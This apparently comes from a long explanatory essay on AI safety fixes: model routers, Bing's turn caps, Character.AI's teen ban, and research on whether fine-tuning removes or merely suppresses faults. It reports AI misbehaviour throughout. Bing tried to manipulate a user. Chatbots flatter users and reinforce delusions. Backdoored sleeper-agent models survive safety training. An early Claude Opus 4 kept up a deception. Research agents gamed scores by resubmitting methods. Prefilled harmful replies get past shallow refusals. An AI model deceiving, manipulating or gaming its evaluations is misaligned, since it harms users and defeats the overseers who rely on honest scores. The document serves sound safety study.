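The overall failure rate on risky messages is c × b₂ + (1 − c) × b₁, where c is the share of those messages that reach the second model, and b₁ and b₂ are how often the first and second models handle them badly. Suppose the first model fails 40% of the time, the second fails 10% of the time, and the router catches 70% of risky messages. The overall failure rate is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. A router that caught every risky message would lower it to 10%, while a perfect second model would lower it only to 12%, because the first model would still answer the messages that the router missed.

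A router that checks messages one at a time will miss danger that builds up over a conversation or, according to OpenAI's May 2026 account, across separate chats. To address this, OpenAI gave short notes about earlier warning signs to the model that writes the answers. In the company's own tests across several conversations, these changes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. A router could use such notes too.

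Catching more cases also means diverting more people who are fine, perhaps including Lex. How much a false positive matters depends on the second model. If it replies as well as the first, the user loses very little. But a programmer may get worse code if a hacking classifier moves them to a weaker model.

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block before any output when the subject is biology, frontier AI development or the model's reasoning, because it measures few false positives there. It doesn't charge for requests blocked as cybersecurity risks, which suggests that its cybersecurity classifiers make more mistakes than the others.

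Even if a router detects every conversation it should redirect, it achieves little when the second model has the same fault. In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the retrained GPT-5 scored 92% and the previous version scored 27%. If a router had sent those conversations to the previous version, most would still have been handled badly. Models from different companies can also share a fault. For example, switching between the four models that did worst in Peart and colleagues' long conversations would have helped very few users.

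When a request for dangerous help is sent to a weaker model, the risk depends on what that model can still do. Anthropic reported at launch that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. But in that test, Anthropic had Fable 5 block flagged requests instead of passing them on, and made no attempt to evade the safeguards. In the app, those requests would have gone to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may well have refused them. The test therefore doesn't show what a user would get from the two models together.

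The second model also receives the earlier conversation. Suppose GPT-4o has agreed in 30 messages that a user's neighbours are spying on him, and the router sends his next message to a more careful model. The new model processes all 30 replies as the chatbot's side of the conversation. It may contradict them, but the findings of *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggest that they will make it more likely to agree with him.

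Anthropic's API can switch models in the middle of a reply. If the developer displays text as the model writes it, the second model receives the partial reply and continues from there. Otherwise, the API discards the partial reply and the second model answers from the beginning. Continuing is smoother for the user, who has already seen the first part, but the second model has to build on text that a classifier cut short. Anthropic advises developers to discard partial text when a model refuses and no other model takes over, so starting again seems safer when the user hasn't seen anything yet.

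With OpenAI's per-message routing, the conversation could also return to the first model as soon as a message looked ordinary. A person in distress may well follow an alarming message with a calm one. The first model would then have the other model's careful reply in its context, which might help, but its tendencies would be unchanged.

After a switch, Anthropic lets users return to Fable 5 from the model menu at any time. The classifiers still check each new request along with the earlier conversation, so the protection doesn't depend on the user staying with the weaker model. In OpenAI's system, choosing GPT-4o again had no effect on the next sensitive message, because the router overrode the user's choice.

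Because the conversation stays on the weaker model, one false positive can affect many later messages. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags someone's third message, and they send 20 more about something harmless. If they don't change the model back, Opus answers all 20. A company that counts only wrongly flagged requests will therefore underestimate how much of its users' work it has moved to a weaker model.

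## What do conversation limits and removed features achieve?

A product limit keeps a conversation from becoming risky, instead of passing a risky one to another model as a router does. The operator can cap the number of turns, switch off a feature, or exclude a group of users such as children. These limits don't change the model's weights, so the model would still respond as before to any text they now keep from it.

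The number of bad replies depends on two things:

bad replies = Σ f(context) × b(context)

Here f is how often a context occurs, b is how often the model replies badly to it, and the sum runs over all contexts. Training is meant to lower b. A product limit lowers f for some contexts, ideally to zero, and does not change b.

A cap on conversation length helps only if length, or something that builds up with it, causes the bad replies. Suppose a model replies badly on 0.1% of turns up to the fifth, 1% of turns from the sixth to the fifteenth, and 5% of turns after that. A hundred conversations of 20 turns would contain about 36 bad replies. If a five-turn cap made users split each conversation into four short ones, they would see only two. But if the model replied badly on 1% of turns regardless of conversation length, they would see 20 with or without the cap.

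### Bing's five turns

In February 2023, Microsoft let a limited group of people try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and some of them soon published disturbing conversations. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to convince him that his marriage was unhappy. It insisted to another user that the year was still 2022 and called the user "wrong, confused, and rude".

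Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suspected this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. More than two years later, xAI blamed a similar mirroring of tone for Grok's antisemitic posts.

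On 17 February, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the context had to be cleared. Since clearing the context already dealt with confusion within a session, the daily cap, which allowed ten full sessions, may have served mainly to limit how many times one person could try to provoke the chatbot.

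A cap of five or six turns would have interrupted at least one Bing session in ten. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% had at least 15, while a six-turn session has 12. Microsoft justified the caps partly by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That figure makes the caps sound less disruptive than they were, because if the count includes Bing's replies, 50 messages are 25 turns, five times the five-turn limit.

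Users asked for longer chats, and on 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. It wrote that it had set the original caps in response to "a handful of cases" involving long sessions, which its internal testing would not typically find. Microsoft had opened the preview partly to find such sessions. It also planned to stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily limit, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*.

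Microsoft next raised the cap to 8 turns. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a tagging system that helped the model distinguish between the user's input, search content and its own replies. This addressed the first of Microsoft's two suspected causes. gHacks took the higher cap as a sign that the tags were working, but user complaints also gave Microsoft a reason to raise it.

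Microsoft's later explanations were vaguer. When it raised the limit to 10 turns per session, its vice president Yusuf Mehdi cited only "steady progress with quality of experience," according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported that the limits then rose to 15 turns per session and 150 per day. By 31 March they were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

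Six weeks after the first cap, Bing again allowed sessions as long as those in which Microsoft had first reported trouble. Either the chatbot now handled them better or the company had decided to accept more risk. To find out which, a tester would have had to run the same long conversations through the February and March versions.

### Is length the cause?

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how well models perform when a user explains a task bit by bit. They split 600 instructions into pieces, covering tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for his snowball fight, then adds over the next turns that he makes 20 an hour, that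 he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the model received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time from complete instructions and 46.0% of the time from instructions in pieces. The rewording did not explain the drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original scores when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list.

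The models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early, and then relied on it even after new information had made it wrong. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than when they had complete instructions, but the gap between the best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Lowering the temperature to zero did little to narrow that gap.

These results give little support to a cap on turns. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, performance fell even when the user spread the information over just two turns. A five-turn limit would leave most of this problem in place, because it arises when the model answers before it has all the facts.

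The results are much better evidence for clearing the context. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when it received the information in pieces. It scored 76.6% when the user restated everything at the end of the same conversation, and 90.9% when the same list came as the first message of a new one. The earlier turns evidently still lowered the score after the model had all the information. Starting a new conversation can prevent this, but only if the user repeats everything relevant, which Bing's users had to do themselves.

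Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. When the instructions came in pieces, Luna lost the least, 13.7 points out of 100, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B lost the most, 22.4 points. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but lost more points than Luna.

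The researchers then replayed the users' messages but replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by an average of 2.7 points. Because it also shortened the conversation, they ran a second version on 264 conversations, repeating the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores in that group rose 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones, which suggests that the gain came from removing what the model had written and that the amount of text made almost no difference.

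But removing the old replies made some results worse. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Coding scores fell by 13.3 points on average, perhaps because the models lost code they had been building on. When the researchers replaced one reply at a time, the effect had almost no relation to how far the reply was from the end of the conversation. A rule that clears everything after a fixed number of turns will therefore discard useful replies along with harmful ones.

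Access to search results doesn't remove the problem either, which matters for a product like Bing. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested several ways of retrieving documents for a model, and all of them gave worse answers on average when the question unfolded over several turns. It found losses without retrieval too. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third. This is weaker evidence that the earlier turns lowered the score, because follow-up questions may simply be harder.

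Researchers disagree about how to describe the fault. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, rather than to a lack of ability. The high scores on complete instructions fit that view. The paper also reports a method that significantly reduces the loss in performance, so an operator may have alternatives to capping conversation length.

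### Conversations with people in distress

The experiments on code and snowballs measure wrong answers, but the most serious complaints about long conversations concern people in distress. In August 2025, facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*).

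A long conversation changes only the context, although the word "degrade" could suggest that it weakens the model's training. The model may respond less safely to a long context. Starting a new conversation restores its usual response to a short one, unless the product carries over memories of earlier chats.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots to measure the effect of added context. They had other models write the chatbot's next reply to excerpts of up to 20 messages, then repeated the test with more of the original conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

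Removing those 350 messages would prevent about a quarter of the failures. A cap might prevent more in practice, because the excerpts come from conversations that had already gone wrong, and some of those might not have gone wrong in short sessions. The sample is small, though, and because the users' messages were replayed, users couldn't react to the new replies.

The effect also varied by behaviour. After the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown a behaviour, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies suggesting a personal relationship by about 6. They found no clear effect on flattery, so a cap on messages probably wouldn't help with a chatbot that praises every business plan.

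Clearing the context can also remove information that the model needs to detect danger. A five-turn cap would split one of Peart and colleagues' 21-turn conversations into five sessions, and the model might never have enough warning signs in context at once to detect the danger. Ending the session could leave a distressed person with a prompt to start a new topic just when they need a reply.

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks during long sessions, rather than impose a hard cap. Users could ignore the reminders. According to OpenAI, its safety updates of May 2026 improved the rate of safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It does not give the rates before or after the updates, so the share of responses that are still unsafe is unknown.

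### Excluding people or removing a feature

Character.AI, a service where people talk to virtual characters, went further than capping chat time for younger users. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 October that, after several lawsuits over harm to children, the company would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November and limit their chat time until then, at first to two hours a day. The company said it was working on other ways for teenagers to use the characters, such as making videos, stories and streams. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in force from 25 November.

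The announcement left open-ended chat available to adults. If the characters still run on the same model, a 15-year-old whom the service mistakes for an adult will get the same replies as before the ban. The protection therefore depends on the age check. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-estimation model with outside services such as Persona, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban, but that the planned age checks raised questions.

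An age check misses some minors and mistakes some adults for minors. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 10,000 of them under 18, and its check identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 2% of the adults. The check would leave 1,000 minors with access to open-ended chat and take it away from 1,800 adults, at least until they proved their age.

Even a perfect age check would work only where the company applies it. Meta, which runs several social and messaging apps, has restricted teenagers' access to its AI characters. For that restriction to work, each app that offers the characters has to identify teenagers' accounts.

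The effect of removing a feature also depends on where it is removed. People can use Grok on X and through its own website and app, so the effect of the limits xAI put on image editing in January 2026 depends on which of these they cover. An outside tester would have to try the feature in each place, with free and paid accounts, and try again after updates. A block that works in one place doesn't show that the feature is blocked in the others, because the model can still make the same edits.

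### A certain rule and its cost

A turn limit is more dependable than a system prompt, which can lose influence over a long conversation, or a classifier, which has to judge each message. Software counts the turns, so users can't get around the limit by rewording their messages. The operator can also introduce it within days, without understanding why the model fails. Microsoft limited Bing to five turns per conversation about ten days into its preview, when it had two suspected causes and no proven remedy for either.

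The number of turns, which the software counts, is only a rough guide to danger. Microsoft's cap would have interrupted at least 10% of sessions to prevent what the company called a handful of cases. Bing users could carry on at once in a new session, so an interruption was usually a minor inconvenience. It was more disruptive for someone who had spent five turns explaining a problem and had to begin again.

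Based on Microsoft's figures, a looser cap may have been a better compromise. A limit of 14 turns, or 28 messages, would have kept every session below the 15 questions at which the company reported trouble. It would have interrupted fewer than 10% of sessions, but it would also have given more people time to provoke the chatbot.

Character.AI's teenage users lost much more, because they couldn't start a new session and continue. Open-ended chat was removed for those who had used the characters for harmless stories or jokes as well as for those at risk. The argument for removing it anyway is that harm from such conversations can be severe and builds up in ways that detectors often miss. That argument is weaker if many of the teenagers move to another chatbot with fewer protections, which Character.AI would not see in its own figures.

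## Does fine-tuning remove a behaviour or suppress it?

Unlike the fixes described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it could remove a fault from the model itself. But in the cases researchers have examined most closely, fine-tuning made a behaviour rarer and left most of the underlying mechanism intact.

A suppressed behaviour may come back in a kind of conversation the training didn't cover, or after the company trains the model for another purpose. Researchers check for this by testing the model on cases unlike the training examples, and by measuring how easily the behaviour can be brought back.

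### Examples, rewards and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate sample replies. To repair the chatbot that praises every plan, a company might collect a few thousand replies that name a plan's main risk. For each token in a sample reply, training tries to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −log p(token | preceding text; weights)

If the model gives "risky" a probability of 0.2 where the sample reply uses it, the loss is 1.61. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the loss and changes the weights slightly to lower it. Once the probability reaches 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

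In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. The grader is usually another model, which may have learned from people's ratings. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, and most versions lower the score if the model moves too far from its starting point. A single score contains much less information than a written example, and the model learns whatever earns a high score. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style, for instance, also taught its models to mention goblins.

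Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. Developers can use the pairs to train a grader for reinforcement learning, or they can skip the grader and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give its loss, which for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

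P is the probability of the preferred reply under the new weights divided by its probability under the original weights. N is the same ratio for the rejected reply. As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

At the start of training, the new and original weights are identical, so P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of a candid reply and halves that of a flattering one, so that P is 2 and N is 0.5. With β at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. A larger β would make the loss small after a smaller shift, so training would tend to keep the model closer to the original.

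The loss would also be 0.41 if both replies became less likely, as long as P stayed four times as large as N. More importantly, none of these methods directly rewards a particular change inside the model. Training can make flattery rarer by removing whatever produces it or by leaving that in place and bypassing it, and either can lower the loss.

### Weights that can be detached

A company doesn't have to change all of a model's weights to fine-tune it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them:

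new weights = W + B × A

Here W is one of the model's large tables of weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product is the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows, the company trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

A LoRA fix adds weights that the company can store separately, attach for one product and leave off for another. Without them, the model computes exactly what it did before. The fix therefore changes the behaviour of the combined model but doesn't remove anything from the original weights.

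### Toxic language in GPT-2

When training changes the original weights directly, it's harder to tell what happened to the old behaviour. Lee and colleagues investigated this in GPT-2 medium, a small early model from OpenAI. They trained a detector to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations and used it to find groups of weights that made insults and obscenities more likely.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of texts, one harmless and one toxic, that continued the same Wikipedia sentence. They made 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

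DPO barely changed the groups of weights that promoted toxic words. Instead, it made tiny changes throughout the model, which together shifted its activations so that they triggered those groups less often. To confirm this, the researchers made seven of the groups easier to trigger, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO.

That last step makes the evidence unusually strong, because it shows that the old weights could still produce the old behaviour. But the evidence comes from one small model and concerns a fault that consists largely of using particular words. Lee and colleagues also suspect that the training method encouraged this result, because it compares the model with the original and discourages large changes.

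### An old ability in a thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied even simpler models, whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often certain letters appear in a string, with many examples for "a" and very few for "b". They then fine-tuned it to count only "b", using strings that often or always contained exactly one more "b" than "a".

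The model could get these right by counting the "a"s and adding one. This shortcut gives the correct answer for a string with three "a"s and four "b"s, but it would still give four if there were seven "b"s. When the model learned the shortcut, it kept its old ability and added a small adjustment, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. After fine-tuning with small weight changes, removing just 5 to 15 of the model's processing units restored much of its accuracy at counting "a"s.

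Fine-tuning in these experiments often produced a thin wrapper, but it altered more of the original calculation when the training made larger changes at each step and the data contained no shortcut.

The researchers also tested small language models that write children's stories. They pre-trained models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. For comparison, they pre-trained another model only on stories without twists. They then trained all the models to write twists and measured how quickly they learned. The table compares one of the fine-tuned models with the model pre-trained without twists.

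| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Pre-trained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

At the start, a tester who only read the stories would have found no difference between the two models. The fine-tuned one then learned much faster, which suggests that it had kept most of what it needed. The percentages are uncertain because nearly all of them are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. But the models' training losses showed the same pattern, and so did detectors that checked their activations for information about twists.

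### The first words of a refusal

Safety training can also be shallow in that it mainly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model of similar size on 330 harmful requests. The Llama model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The version of Llama without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pre-training to continue a refusal once it had begun one, so safety training could succeed by changing little more than the opening of its replies.

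The probability of a reply explains why this is fragile:

p(harmful reply | request) = p(first token | request) × p(rest | request, first token)

If training reduces the first factor to 0.001, the whole reply becomes very unlikely even if the second factor is still 1. But the model will still produce the rest of the reply if something gets it past the first token. Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models token by token and found that their probabilities differed most in the first few tokens. When a harmful reply was already five tokens long, the Llama chat model continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% at 40 tokens.

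The training data helps to explain this. People who write sample refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the grader can almost never penalise what follows one.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained the Llama model further on 256 examples in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary tasks to preserve its other behaviour. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With the first 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to two kinds of attack that the examples didn't imitate, though one still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Its score on a general measure of usefulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

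Later work supports the view that shallow training is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces training examples in stages. On three models, the staged version reduced the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much in total, and the effect lasted well beyond the opening of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that information about harmfulness becomes clearer in a model's activations as a harmful reply gets longer, particularly at the markers that normally open the chatbot's turn. So a model that continues a harmful reply may still carry a signal that the reply is harmful, but the link from that signal to a refusal is too weak.

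### Behaviour that survived safety training

In these experiments, safety training at least reduced the behaviour on the tests. But it may miss a behaviour entirely if that behaviour appears only in rare circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to behave badly when their input contained a particular trigger, and normally otherwise.

The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that this hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even training on examples chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, that last kind of training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on inputs that only resembled it and looked safer than they were.

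The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so the result doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces anything similar. It does show that safety training can succeed on every case a company tests and leave a rarer one untouched. The survey also mentions an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes kept up a deception when testers questioned it. That deception persisted within a conversation, which isn't evidence about what survives training.

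### A persona that training can turn up or down

Some training changes a model much more broadly than its examples suggest. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked the model 44 questions, mostly on unrelated subjects, and counted replies that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

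When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers from the same fields did not have this effect. Researchers call this spread of harmful answers from one subject to unrelated ones "emergent misalignment".

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's activations into 2.1 million simpler components called features. They picked out the 1,000 features that had become most active after the harmful training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment. The most influential one corresponds to a toxic character. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious replies, and steering the retrained models away from it suppressed such replies.

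Further training could reverse the damage too. A model that had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code returned to normal after fine-tuning on about 200 good examples. Even good examples unrelated to safety could have this effect.

This is deeper than a change to the opening words, because it affects answers on many subjects at once. But if so few examples can switch the toxic character off, they have probably made it less active without erasing it. Wang and colleagues found the character among the features of an autoencoder they trained on text from GPT-4o's pre-training, in the hope that the important features form there. Their 44 questions are a good test of whether the misalignment spreads to new subjects, but a weaker test of the ten features, because the researchers used the same questions to choose those features.

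Research on other models supports this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering individual features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of replies, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

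*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compares them with random directions as a control. This supports the idea that harmful fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. An operator should therefore be cautious about calling a successful reversal a cure, because the restored model may be able to adopt the same villainous persona as the original could.

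### Keeping something out from the start

If fine-tuning tends to leave old abilities in the model, a developer could try to keep the model from ever learning them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for doing this by filtering the pre-training data, which it says gives open-weight models tamper-resistant safeguards. This fits the plot-twist experiment, in which the model that had never seen plot twists took longer to learn them. It did eventually learn them, so missing knowledge slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

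Filtering suits narrow technical knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon. It would be very hard to use against flattery, because praise appears throughout ordinary writing and a chatbot sometimes needs to give it. It's also a slow way to fix an existing product, because the developer has to pre-train a new model. And it can't stop a user or a search tool from adding the missing information to the context.

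### Ten faults and many new cases

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the broadest recent test of fine-tuning as a repair. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Most of the work used open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

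For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five tests at once. The researchers measured progress as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve the score on just one test gets zero overall. This mattered because methods that the agents had developed against a single test didn't generalise.

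Chen and colleagues checked new cases more thoroughly than the older studies did. They kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method improved on the original model in all ten tests. They also ran conversations of up to five turns in which another AI model invented scenarios, and the chosen methods did better for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

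The hidden tests were new, but Chen and colleagues required each one to involve the same mechanism as the tests the agents could work on. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, for example, and a model that improved on one might still fail on the other. For sycophancy, they targeted giving way to a user's stated belief, which is narrower than flattery in general.

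The improvements were also partial. In a side experiment on sycophancy, two runs with the complete system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. Every test measured what the models wrote, so none shows whether the old behaviour was still available inside the model. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well undergo.

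The researchers also tried the approach on a model much closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. After training on around 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score.

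The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. They excluded these attempts and report that none became a final method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more general worry, that research by AI agents could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This worry applies mainly to faults that nobody can measure well. Independent tests offer some protection for the ten faults in this study, but a company trying to fix vaguer kinds of flattery would have less protection.

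### OpenAI's retraining for conversations about distress

OpenAI's update to GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 is a rare example of a targeted fix with published results from before and after. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies to people in distress, and more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's replies or giving advice. OpenAI then trained the model further, but it doesn't say which method it used.

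OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new model with the version of 15 August. An automated grader checked each reply for content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Test | 15 August | 3 October | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
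| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

The two new tests show by far the largest gains, but they probably exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a different 10% of conversations. The first would score zero on a test made only from its own failures, and the second would look far better. The older tests are also deliberately difficult, but they existed before this update, so their smaller gains may be a better guide.

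OpenAI also estimated that, in real use, replies that fell short of its guidelines became about 65% less common in difficult conversations about mental health, 65% less common in those about suicide and self-harm, and 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. But OpenAI attributes the fall for suicide and self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so retraining doesn't explain all of it.

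Such conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about one in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts. Small changes in how a detector selects these messages could noticeably change the estimated improvement. OpenAI warns that its measurements may not be comparable over time.

OpenAI tested its latest models in long conversations as well as short exchanges. It made the long ones especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that the models remained more than 95% reliable in them. This suggests the training carried over to contexts where earlier safeguards had weakened. But OpenAI wrote in 2026 that recognising risks that become clear only over time remains a difficult, long-term challenge.

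The addendum compares the models themselves, so its results support the claim that the October model behaved better than the August one without help from a router or a new product rule. They don't show whether the earlier tendencies are gone. To show that, OpenAI would have to report how the model behaves in kinds of conversation that its guides and clinicians didn't cover, and how much unrelated training it takes before the old replies return.

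### Side effects

A change in the weights can affect any conversation, including ones unrelated to the fault. Many of these effects were good in OpenAI's update. Scores rose in 12 of the addendum's 13 categories of forbidden content, most of which aren't directly related to distress, and fell slightly for extremism. The new model also resisted known jailbreaks better in all four groups that OpenAI tested.

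The new model did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate at which it made up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The drop in accuracy is small enough to be chance, but the rise in made-up answers is less likely to be. The addendum doesn't establish that the training on distress caused either change, and it gives no figures for how often the new model refuses harmless requests.

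Chen and colleagues' methods did clearer damage to other abilities. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and for five faults their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100. The method that reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its success is measured, also lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. The researchers had a rule to reject methods that damaged general abilities, but their tests were so small that a method could pass with a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, which a company with millions of users would notice.

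Side effects can be far more serious than lower scores. After GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about cars, it began to recommend crime. Another training update made the same model flatter its users. After a training change, as after a prompt edit, the company has to rerun its other tests before release.

### Later training

A company's next round of training can weaken an earlier fix, even if the new training has a harmless purpose. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on three ordinary tasks and measured how often the models then gave harmful answers.

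| Further training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

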